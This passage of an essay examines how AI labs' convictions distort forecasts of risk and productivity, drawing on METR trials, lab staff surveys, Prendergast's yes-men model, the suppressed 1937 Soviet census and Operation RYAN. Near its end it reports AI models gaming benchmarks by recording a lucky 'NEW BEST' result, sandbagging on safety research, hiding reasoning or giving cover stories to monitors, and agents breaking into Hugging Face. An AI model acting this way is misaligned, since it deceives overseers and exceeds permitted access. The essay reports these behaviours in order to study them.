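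Jacob Coxon left Anthropic for almost the opposite reason. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes his resignation post of September 8, 2026, in which he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His complaint makes sense only if scaling works, but he rejected the belief that the labs could handle the result.

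Steven Adler, a safety researcher, had said something similar after leaving OpenAI, calling the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). By early October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. According to "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns" (Digital Market Reports), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed. Of these departures, Robinson's probably bears most directly on forecasts, because he was responsible for the documents in which OpenAI tells the public how risky its models are.

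LeCun and Coxon would disagree about almost everything, but their departures push a lab's average opinion towards the same view. If people who think scaling will fail and people who think it will succeed disastrously both leave, those who remain will tend to believe that AI will become very powerful and that their company can manage it. They may be right, but their agreement would not be evidence of that.

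How far this has gone is unclear. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August 2024. That is a large share, but it would be more informative if we knew what share of other staff left in the same period. OpenAI could also have hired replacements who were just as worried about safety.

Some worried people remain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A lab that tolerates such a reply from a senior employee is not suppressing all dissent.

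But one prominent person's dissent is weak evidence that junior people feel safe dissenting. In January 1949, Kohler told Washington that Varga's survival pointed to an unresolved disagreement at the top of the Soviet regime (*The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Kohler) to the Secretary of State*, 1949). He may have been right about the leadership, but Varga's junior colleagues had already lost their jobs or recanted, and Varga himself gave in two months later. A better test of a lab would be whether a first-year employee could publish a reply like Hubinger's.

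### Whether worried staff should leave

In "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to quit. One argument for leaving is that labs need skilled people, so researchers who quit may slow a lab down. People who leave can also speak more freely, as Brundage wanted to. And a resignation is more convincing than a complaint because the person gives something up. By Hopkins's count, Coxon's post had 104 million views within a day, and it prompted one of Anthropic's senior researchers to agree with him publicly, which an internal memo probably would not have done.

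The case for staying is that outsiders can't see unreleased models or take part in decisions about them. Departures can also corrupt a lab's forecasts. Suppose ten analysts estimate the chance that a planned system will cause a disaster:

| | Five analysts | Three analysts | Two analysts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 2% | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| After the most worried leave | 2% | 10% | – | 5% |

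The average has more than halved, although the system is as dangerous as before. An executive who saw only the two averages might think the safety work was succeeding. The lab could avoid this mistake by comparing only the analysts present both times, but it would still have lost the two people most likely to notice a danger the others missed.

The case for staying at a lab closely resembles the race doctrine. An employee says that a less careful person would take their job if they left, much as a lab says that a less careful competitor would take its place at the frontier. Both may be right, but each argument depends on forecasts about who the replacement would be and how much influence the careful party has. Both the employee and the lab have a financial reason to make forecasts that favor staying.

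Leaving doesn't reliably slow the race either. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor. When a worried researcher moves to another frontier lab, the main effect is that a different company employs them. But a researcher who goes to METR, a university or a government takes knowledge of the labs to people who can check the labs' forecasts.

Bengio's advice is therefore strongest for people whose warnings no longer affect anything inside their company, especially if they know something outsiders could act on. It is weaker for someone who can still delay a release or change a risk estimate. As long as the labs make most of the important decisions, a mass departure would leave those decisions to the people least worried about them. That would be worth it only if governments, courts or investors responded strongly enough to compensate. Employees who stay can test their reasoning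 by naming a decision they changed in the past year and by writing down now what would make them leave.

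## Measurements that are trusted, avoided or suppressed

Staff who stay at a lab and speak freely still need good data to forecast well. An organization's convictions can affect that data before any forecaster sees it, because managers decide what to measure, which surprising results to recheck and what to publish. The Soviet leadership interfered at all three points during the 1937 census. AI companies have a milder version of the problem when they try to measure how much AI speeds up their own work.

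### The 1937 census

In January 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. The state's statisticians had privately estimated 160.5 million, and their figures showed the population falling during 1933, a year of famine. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) cites the memoirs of Mikhail Kurman, who worked for the statistical administration and recalled that Stalin had added about 8 million on his own initiative. Stalin told the head of the administration that he himself knew which figure to give. In December 1935 he claimed that the population was growing by about 3 million a year, and offered this as proof of Soviet prosperity.

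A census would test that claim. The government had planned one for December 1933 and postponed it four times, probably because it would show how many people had died. Stalin edited the form himself. He removed the questions that separated permanent residents from temporary ones, which made mistakes harder to catch, and added a question about religion. Census takers counted the population on January 6, 1937, and found far fewer people than any of the usual projections implied.

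| Population in January 1937 | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 162.0 million | The census count |
| 170–172 million | The official figure for the start of 1933 (165.7 million), plus registered births, minus registered deaths |
| 177 million, usually rounded to 180 million | Stalin's 168 million for the end of 1933, plus 3 million a year for three years |
| 186.4 million | The 1926 census count, plus a calculated rate of natural growth |

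The highest projection, in von Geldern's *The Lost Census*, implies growth of about 2.3% a year, more than twice the census rate. Some accounts give 180 million for a different year. The Moscow Times' *'39 Census Tells Extent of Purges* gets that figure for 1939 by adding Stalin's annual growth figure to the 1926 count.

The projection of 170–172 million was based on records rather than speeches, but officials had failed to record many deaths. In 1933 Kiev's street cleaners picked up 9,472 bodies, but officials registered only 3,991. The statistical administration also received no reports on executions or on the deaths of prisoners and exiles. The leadership had decided that deaths were being overcounted. A government decree of September 1935 accused class enemies in the registry offices of hiding population growth by registering the same deaths several times. Anyone who believed this would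 see a low population count as more sabotage.

Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical administration, considered whether his staff had simply missed people. Five days after the census, he ordered them to recount any settlement where they might have done so. They went back to 25,000 settlements and found 4,887 more people, about one for every five settlements.

Kraval's *Report on the Census* (February 1937) gave Stalin the true count of 162,003,225 and called the earlier figures "steeply inflated". Kraval presented the news as favorably as he could, pointing out that the population had grown by 15 million since 1926, faster than in England, Germany or the United States. He linked the losses in Kazakhstan, rural Ukraine and other farming regions to the expulsion of kulaks (better-off peasants whom the state treated as enemies) and to their resistance to collective farming. He reported the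 count honestly, but his explanation followed doctrine, and a planner who relied on it would have learned nothing about hunger.

This did not protect Kraval. In March the police arrested Kurman and three other leading statisticians, and Kraval soon afterwards. The government annulled the census on September 25, and the next day *Pravda* printed an announcement about "crude violations of the principles of statistical science". According to *Censuses on the brink of the War*, a firing squad executed Kraval that same day. Tolts writes that three successive heads of the administration were executed between 1937 and 1939. The government probably suppressed the results mainly because of the famine, but it was also embarrassing that 57% of the people who answered the question about religion had said they were believers.

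The government held another census in January 1939. The new head of the administration, Ivan Sautin, reported a population of 167.3 million to Stalin on February 10. A month later Stalin announced 170 million, and the official result became 170.6 million. Statisticians reached that figure by including doubtful supplementary forms and adding 1% for people they had supposedly missed. They also moved the forms of 758,743 people, almost certainly prisoners in Russian camps, to Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which disguised the size of the camps and the losses from famine. Stalin blamed staff at Gosplan for the old forecast that the population would grow by 3 to 4 million a year, and called it a fantasy or worse.

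The suppressed 1937 census was close to the truth. Tolts's *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census* starts from a corrected 1939 count of 167.6 million and subtracts the natural growth since 1937, estimated at either 5.4 or 6.0 million, which gives 162.2 or 161.6 million for 1937. The projection from registered births and deaths was about 5–6% too high.

Stalin knew that his population figure of 168 million was inflated, so he was partly lying about a famine rather than holding a mistaken belief. But officials who had never seen the private estimate had to use the published figures. Tolts doubts that the official regional totals could have helped anyone organize food rations. The next census was not held until 1959.

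### METR's trial and its successors

AI companies have no measure of AI's effect on their research as clear as the census. METR ran the best-known test of AI's effect on programmers between February and June 2025. The result is out of date because AI has improved so much since then, but the trial remains an unusually good comparison of what people believed with what happened.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. Most who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

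The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually added 19%, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned that the result partly reflected the projects, which were large, mature and already very familiar to the programmers.

Outside experts were even further off. Economists expected AI to cut task time by 39%, and machine-learning specialists, some of them from frontier labs, expected 38%, although METR had offered to pay them for accuracy. People can evidently overestimate AI's help without sharing a lab's doctrine. Programmers never do the same task twice under the same conditions, so they can only guess how long it would have taken without AI.

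METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help substantially.

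METR considers these numbers unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time on three of them by 60% and make no difference to the others. The true saving is 18%, but if the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no saving. Programmers' strong belief in AI therefore made it look less useful than it was. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but could say little about how much.

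METR also tried a cheaper method. For its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher collected 5,305 records of seven METR staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff spent gave a time-savings factor of between 1.5 and 13.

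The researcher regards these as rough upper limits on any real gain in productivity. Someone who works four times as fast for half an eight-hour day, and at normal speed for the other half, does 20 hours' worth of work, or 2.5 times as much as usual. People also use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done, which made up about 47% of the estimated hours in a small sample of one employee's work. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates from code changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

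For this reason METR now distinguishes speed from value. A researcher who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of two days has gained a lot of speed but little value if the project didn't need the dashboard. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

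METR's own employees reported the lowest gains from AI of any group. METR suspects that they had learned from its trial how easily people overestimate AI. It also allows that they may have overcorrected, which would be a case of doctrine distorting estimates inside an evaluator.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it surveyed 16 employees, who estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%. The mean increase was 152%, or about 2.5 times normal productivity. These figures are quoted in a discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from Redwood Research. Without one answer of 700%, the mean would be about 115%.

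METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic also relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's formal tests could no longer settle the question because the model scored too well on them.

In April, Anthropic asked 18 people whether Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings, but a company that follows up only the answers that surprise it will correct errors in only one direction. The sample was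 also so small that, even if Anthropic had chosen it at random, one "yes" would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from almost none of the staff to 27%.

Anthropic separately asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity compared with having no AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that 130 employees took part. The geometric mean of their answers, an average that limits the effect of extreme values, was about four times. Redwood Research noted that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical employees could each work four hours for every hour they work now.

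| Measurement | People | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | 16 programmers | Time on randomly assigned tasks | 19% longer |
| METR's trial, from August 2025 | 57 programmers | Time on randomly assigned tasks | 18% shorter (returning), 4% shorter (new) |
| METR's transcripts, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | Time on tasks done with AI | 1.5 to 13 times faster |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Own estimate of value | 1.4 to 2 times |
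| METR's survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Own estimate of speed | 3 times |
| Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Own estimate of productivity | 2.5 times |
| Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview | 130 staff | Own estimate of productivity | 4 times |

The rows describe different people, models and quantities, so much of the spread may be real. Anthropic's staff had better models than METR's first volunteers and more experience with them. But the rows based on randomly assigned tasks show much smaller effects than those based on opinion. Counting output can also overstate the gain. Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. It thought the true gain was also a bit lower than the fourfold figure from the survey.

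### From faster work to faster progress

To forecast its next model, a lab needs to know how much AI speeds up research as a whole. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain multiplied overall progress by less than two, because testing ideas also takes computing power. It thought that doubling the pace would require a gain roughly ten times larger. The simplest formula that fits is:

speed-up in progress = (gain in researchers' productivity)^e

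If a 40-fold gain doubles the pace of progress, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's guess that engineers working ten times faster would speed up progress by 70% implies a similar e of 0.23. But nobody can measure e precisely, and if it were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace.

Anthropic also measured progress directly, using an index that combines hundreds of tests. In the period before Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as it had earlier, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the acceleration to human research, but admitted that this was the evidence it was least able to support in public. The explanation is plausible because the models available for that work were earlier and weaker. But it is another self-report, from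 researchers who may be reluctant to credit AI for their discoveries.

Staff had also told Anthropic that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had mostly checked positive claims, so it might have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

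Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. Decrypt (October 2026) reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

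Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, is a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 29, 2026).

Both accounts could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, progress would have slowed without AI, and AI may be contributing a great deal just to keep the index rising steadily. But a company could use this reasoning to defend its doctrine against any result, since a steeper line could be read as AI speeding up research and a steady one as AI preventing a slowdown. To find out whether AI is preventing a slowdown, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. A company also has a reason to find little acceleration in a safety report,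 where acceleration could call for stronger safeguards, and to claim more of it in an interview about new products.

### What a good internal measurement would need

Self-reports suit a doctrine of rapid progress because employees have to guess what their work would have been worth without AI. They base the guess on what they already believe, and hiring has favored people who believe in AI. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. That steady rise may be accurate, but people who assumed steady progress would give much the same answers. If a lab uses such answers to forecast when AI will automate research, and staff hear the forecast before the next survey, their answers will start to reflect the forecast and appear to confirm it.

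A lab could get better answers by asking about value rather than speed. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. A lab could also check whether people's earlier forecasts had come true by asking them the same questions again.

The strongest evidence of AI's effect on productivity would come from taking it away at random. METR has suggested randomly selecting survey participants to go without AI for a month. Labs could run a small version without losing much output. If AI makes people four times as productive, someone who goes without it for a week loses three-quarters of their normal output. Taking AI away from a random 5% of staff each week would therefore reduce the lab's output by about 3.75%, or less if the fourfold figure is too high. The lab would need to keep people from saving their AI-friendly tasks for the following week,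 perhaps by selecting whole teams for longer periods.

AI can also bias measurements. After Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, many with identical code, to get a lucky time. The typical result was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a "NEW BEST". A lab that lets AI report on AI's own contribution should have people check the best results, as Anthropic did in its formal tests. OpenAI's "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) found that one of the company's models did poorer work when people framed a task as safety research. Labs should therefore also measure AI's help separately for each kind of research.

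Finally, a lab could announce what it will publish, and when, before it knows the result. Outside reviewers could then ask for any missing figure, and its absence would be informative. A company may have good reasons to keep its research details secret, but it can usually publish the size of a speed-up and how it was measured without revealing what its researchers discovered.

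## What analysts tell their leaders

Executives rarely look at raw measurements. An analyst interprets them, a manager summarizes the analysis, and somebody more senior cuts the summary to a line on a slide. The estimate can change at every step, and it tends to move towards what the person at the top already thinks.

### Why it pays to agree

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how employees can come to shade their reports toward a manager's view even in a firm that sincerely wants good information. The firm rewards good findings so that employees will work hard at finding things out. Often nobody can check a finding before the next pay review, so the manager can only compare it with their own view. The closer a report is to that view, the more competent the work looks. Subordinates therefore gain by guessing what the manager thinks and adjusting their reports to match.

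A simplified version shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst and a manager study a question separately. The analyst also picks up hints about the manager's conclusion, perhaps from remarks in meetings. Call the typical errors of the analyst, the manager and the hints a, m and h, and assume they are independent. The analyst's report will be a weighted average of the analyst's own finding and the manager's apparent view. The best weight on the manager's view depends on what the analyst is trying to do:

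weight if the analyst wants to be right = a² ÷ (a² + m² + h²)

weight if the analyst wants to match the manager = (a² + m²) ÷ (a² + m² + h²)

If all three errors are 10 points, an analyst who wants to be right gives the manager's view a weight of one third, and one who wants to match the manager gives it two thirds. Some deference is sensible because the manager may know something, but rewarding analysts for matching the manager doubles it. If the manager's typical error rises to 20 points, the analyst who wants to be right cuts the weight to one sixth, while the one who wants to match raises it to five sixths. If the manager announces a view before asking, h is zero and the analyst who wants to match gives that view a weight of 1. The analyst then simply repeats the manager's opinion, and the manager may mistake this for confirmation.

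Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better with weaker performance pay, accepting less effort from its staff in return for more honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a firm could get both effort and honesty with a well-designed contract. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, and that the real problem is therefore in government, where no market corrects it.

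Block's objection is a good reason to expect better reporting from an AI company than from a Soviet ministry, but a weak one when the subject is catastrophic risk, because a lab can be wrong about that for years without losing money.

People can also mislead their leaders while sincerely believing what they report. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who would rather not think about a bad future. In the model, denial spreads when it harms others, because colleagues who ignore a danger make everyone's prospects worse. The truth then becomes more painful, and each person has more reason to deny it. Changing how a firm pays people would do little to prevent this, because they aren't trying to please anybody.

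### How 20% becomes 4.25%

Suppose an analyst estimates the risk of a serious accident at 20%, and everyone knows the chief executive puts it at 2%. The estimate passes through three managers, each of whom moves it halfway towards the chief executive's figure. The second column shows the same process for an analyst who estimates the risk at 40%.

| Who reports | Analyst finds 20% | Analyst finds 40% |
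|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 20% | 40% |
| First manager | 11% | 21% |
| Second manager | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| Third manager | 4.25% | 6.75% |

A chief executive who would delay a release at any risk above 10% would have delayed this one on the analyst's figure but will now go ahead, even though no one has told a large lie. The first manager made the biggest change, nine points, and could defend it by saying that the analyst was new or the test artificial. The third changed the figure by about two points.

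The chain also hides changes in the evidence. When the analyst's estimate doubles from 20% to 40%, the figure that reaches the chief executive rises by only 2.5 points. The chain hides disagreement too. If five analysts put the risk at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the chief executive will see five figures between 3% and 5.5%. These look like independent estimates that agree, but most of the agreement came from the managers.

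A chief executive who knew exactly how the managers had changed an estimate could recover the original. But the chief executive can't tell whether managers lowered a 4.25% estimate or reported it honestly, and assuming they had lowered every low estimate would be as misleading as taking them all at face value.

### Operation RYAN

The same process can make a danger look larger if the leaders are more frightened than their staff. In early 1981 the foreign intelligence branch of the KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer program to estimate world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a historical study for the CIA, Fischer (1997) describes how the leadership turned this long-range forecast into a warning of immediate danger. In May 1981 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chairman, addressed a closed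 meeting of KGB officers, where Andropov said that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and military intelligence would look for signs of it in an operation called RYAN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

Soviet leaders had reasons to be afraid. Stalin had rejected repeated warnings of Hitler's invasion in 1941, and Fischer thinks Stalin's successors preferred to assume the worst. From February 1981, American aircraft flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment, in a secret program meant to unsettle Moscow. That summer, 83 Western warships sailed into northern waters without Soviet forces detecting them. The United States was also about to put missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in four to six minutes. All this was good evidence that the Americans could surprise the Soviet Union, but much weaker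 support for Andropov's announcement that they intended to.

The first instructions reached KGB stations abroad in November 1981, and in February 1983 Moscow cabled them that the task had become especially urgent. The version sent to London listed twenty signs of a coming attack. According to CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of*, officers were to count the lit windows and parked cars at important government buildings, watch bankers and church leaders, and notice whether slaughterhouses were killing more cattle. They were also to report any rise in the price paid to blood donors. British donors were not paid, but nobody at the stations dared to tell Moscow.

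Soviet intelligence had tried something similar before the 1941 invasion. It watched the price of mutton, on the theory that the Germans would slaughter sheep to make winter coats for their troops. Hitler expected to win by autumn and didn't prepare for winter, so the indicator gave no warning.

A long list of weak indicators will nearly always produce something to report. Suppose each of the twenty signs independently has a 5% chance of looking unusual in any fortnight for innocent reasons. A station then has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. Ten stations watching twenty signs each would see about ten unusual ones every fortnight even if nobody was planning a war. Lights on late at a ministry are almost as likely in peacetime as before an attack, so by Bayes' rule they should barely raise anyone's estimate of the chance of an attack. But headquarters had asked for signs of preparation,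 and a station that reported only quiet fortnights could look lazy.

Many of the people watching for signs of the attack didn't believe it was coming. Arkadi Guk, who ran the London station, thought the demands "ridiculous" and did the minimum. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, considered the work a waste of time but felt he could not question the order. He created a special staff and a situation center that ran day and night with its own link to Moscow. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later described stations "feeling obliged to report alarming information even if they did not believe it". According to CrimeReads, these reports seemed to confirm Moscow's fears, so Moscow asked for more.

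Another former KGB officer, Yuri Shvets, recalled that material from RYAN went into the daily briefing books of the Politburo, the country's top decision-making body. In late 1983 Sergei Tarasenko, a Foreign Ministry official, saw a top-secret KGB paper reporting that the United States was ready for a first strike. His superiors had him help draft a response for the Politburo. Fischer takes this as a sign that the leadership's fear was genuine. The KGB continued RYAN until November 1991, long after Brezhnev and Andropov had died, and still required its stations to report every two weeks.

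### How much Moscow believed

The most dramatic claim about RYAN is that it nearly started a nuclear war. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its forces rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said KGB headquarters wrongly told its stations that American forces in Europe had gone on alert and suggested that the countdown to an attack might have begun.

The historian Miles disputes this story in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, arguing from East German, Czechoslovak and other archives that RYAN in 1983 was still largely a research project on using computers to analyze intelligence. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and a month before the Able Archer exercise the head of KGB foreign intelligence said that the central decisions had not yet been made. Officials did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. The documents Gordievsky smuggled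 out show that RYAN existed but don't link it to Able Archer, and Soviet leaders don't mention the exercise in their memoirs. Fischer had already noted that senior Soviet officials denied having heard of the exercise, and concluded that it probably impressed the White House more than the Kremlin.

Other writers still think the episode was very dangerous. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, argued from newly declassified American documents that the two countries came closer to war than historians had realized. The National Security Archive cites Soviet contacts who described officials as "literally obsessed by fear of war". Miles objects that such American documents show what Americans believed about Soviet fears, which may not be what Soviet leaders felt.

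Gordievsky is the main source for both the false reporting and the near-war, but the false reporting has more support. Wolf and Shvets also doubted the threat, and cables show what the KGB asked for. Miles weakens the case that RYAN misled the leadership. If officials in Moscow knew that the system was unfinished, they may have discounted its reports.

Miles quotes a remark that makes it less clear what Andropov believed. In July 1981, two months after the speech to KGB officers, Andropov told the head of East Germany's security service that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start" one. He may have been reassuring an ally, or he may have changed his mind. He may also have overstated the threat in May to make his officers pay attention. Subordinates can conform only to the view they think a leader holds, so a leader who exaggerates a danger to motivate them may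 later find the exaggeration repeated in their intelligence reports.

In 1984 American analysts judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. Fischer observes in *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations* that the analysts were certain America would never launch such an attack, and so found it hard to imagine that anyone feared one. Nobody had told them about the secret American flights towards Soviet airspace, which were one of the best reasons to doubt their judgment. If Miles is right, that judgment was still roughly correct.

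### What OpenAI's former staff could say

RYAN's officers kept quiet because they worked for a secret police force. A company's contracts can have a milder version of the same effect. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from disclosing its existence. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign, and said the shares at stake were worth most of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

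Such terms keep information from colleagues and the board as well as the public. Colleagues who stay can't find out why somebody left, and a board that relies on the chief executive's account loses the people most likely to contradict it. A silent departure could mean a better job offer or a serious warning, so it gives no one much reason to change a forecast.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower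 protection covered illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Newer laws have begun to narrow that gap.

OpenAI has since released most former employees from the promise and dropped it from its standard exit papers. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. By September 2026, a researcher could resign from Anthropic, publicly accuse it of gambling with people's lives, and have one of its senior scientists agree.

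The incentives in Prendergast's model remain even after a company removes a contract. Employees still depend on managers for promotion and interesting work, and many own shares that could lose value if the public became alarmed. These pressures are harder to see than a clause in an exit agreement, and a company can't end them with an announcement.

### What staff told Axios

On November 24, 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others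 wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Several employees said that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and people who knew the models directly feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and noted that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

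Both replies describe what the companies will do, but they don't give an estimate of the risk or indicate whether the executives' estimate matches their staff's. Anthropic's point about internal use is still good, because the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on unreleased models.

The report does not show how widespread the doubts are, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small share of two companies with thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones do.

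It is also unclear whether the executives are uninformed or simply disagree. The analysts' warnings may have weakened on the way up, as in the example of the three managers, or the executives may have heard the full warning and decided that the benefits were worth the risk. Someone with access could find out by asking an executive what probability the lab's own analysts had given. A much lower figure than the real one would mean the warning had been lost on the way, while an executive who knew the real figure and rejected it would have been informed and disagreed.

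The leaders' public statements suggest that, unlike the chief executive in the example who believes 2%, they have heard at least part of the message. Altman praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Amodei wrote an essay about the pace of development at the frontier. Hubinger quoted the essay and warned that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

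Ambitious subordinates who know their leaders are worried about AI gain by sounding alarmed too, as KGB officers did. So when leaders and staff agree that AI is dangerous, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as it would be if they agreed that AI was safe. The useful evidence is what staff found in their tests before they knew what anyone senior wanted to hear.

In an AI company, the first report in the chain may come from a model. Researchers have long monitored models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning entirely or produced a "cover story" that satisfied human monitors. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can encourage this. If the reward depends on a monitor's approval, training favors whatever the monitor approves of,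 whether or not it is true. This is Prendergast's problem again, and it can mislead the analyst before any manager handles the estimate.

### Assuming that someone else has it in hand

A warning can also fail because everyone who hears it assumes someone better placed is dealing with it. A safety researcher who sees weak results may assume the executives have a plan, the executives may expect governments to step in if things become dangerous, and officials may trust the labs' engineers to fix the problem. Each knows about the problems in one area and assumes the other areas are in better shape.

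A rough calculation shows how much people can underestimate a risk when they overrate other groups' chances of preventing it. Suppose three groups could each prevent a disaster, and each has an independent 30% chance of succeeding. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Suppose also that each group knows its own chance is 30% but gives the other two an 80% chance each. Each group then puts the chance of disaster at 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 3%. Each has judged its own work correctly but underestimated the danger about twelvefold. If one shared belief could make all three fail together, the true risk would be higher still.

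Relying on specialists is often reasonable, because nobody can check everything and insiders know things that outsiders don't. Secrecy makes it hard to tell when that trust is justified. A company has a motive to hide embarrassing problems, but it also hides security measures and valuable research, so its silence is a poor reason to assume that things are going well and doesn't prove that they are going badly. Without better evidence, a more sensible first guess is that other areas are like the one somebody knows well, rather than much better.

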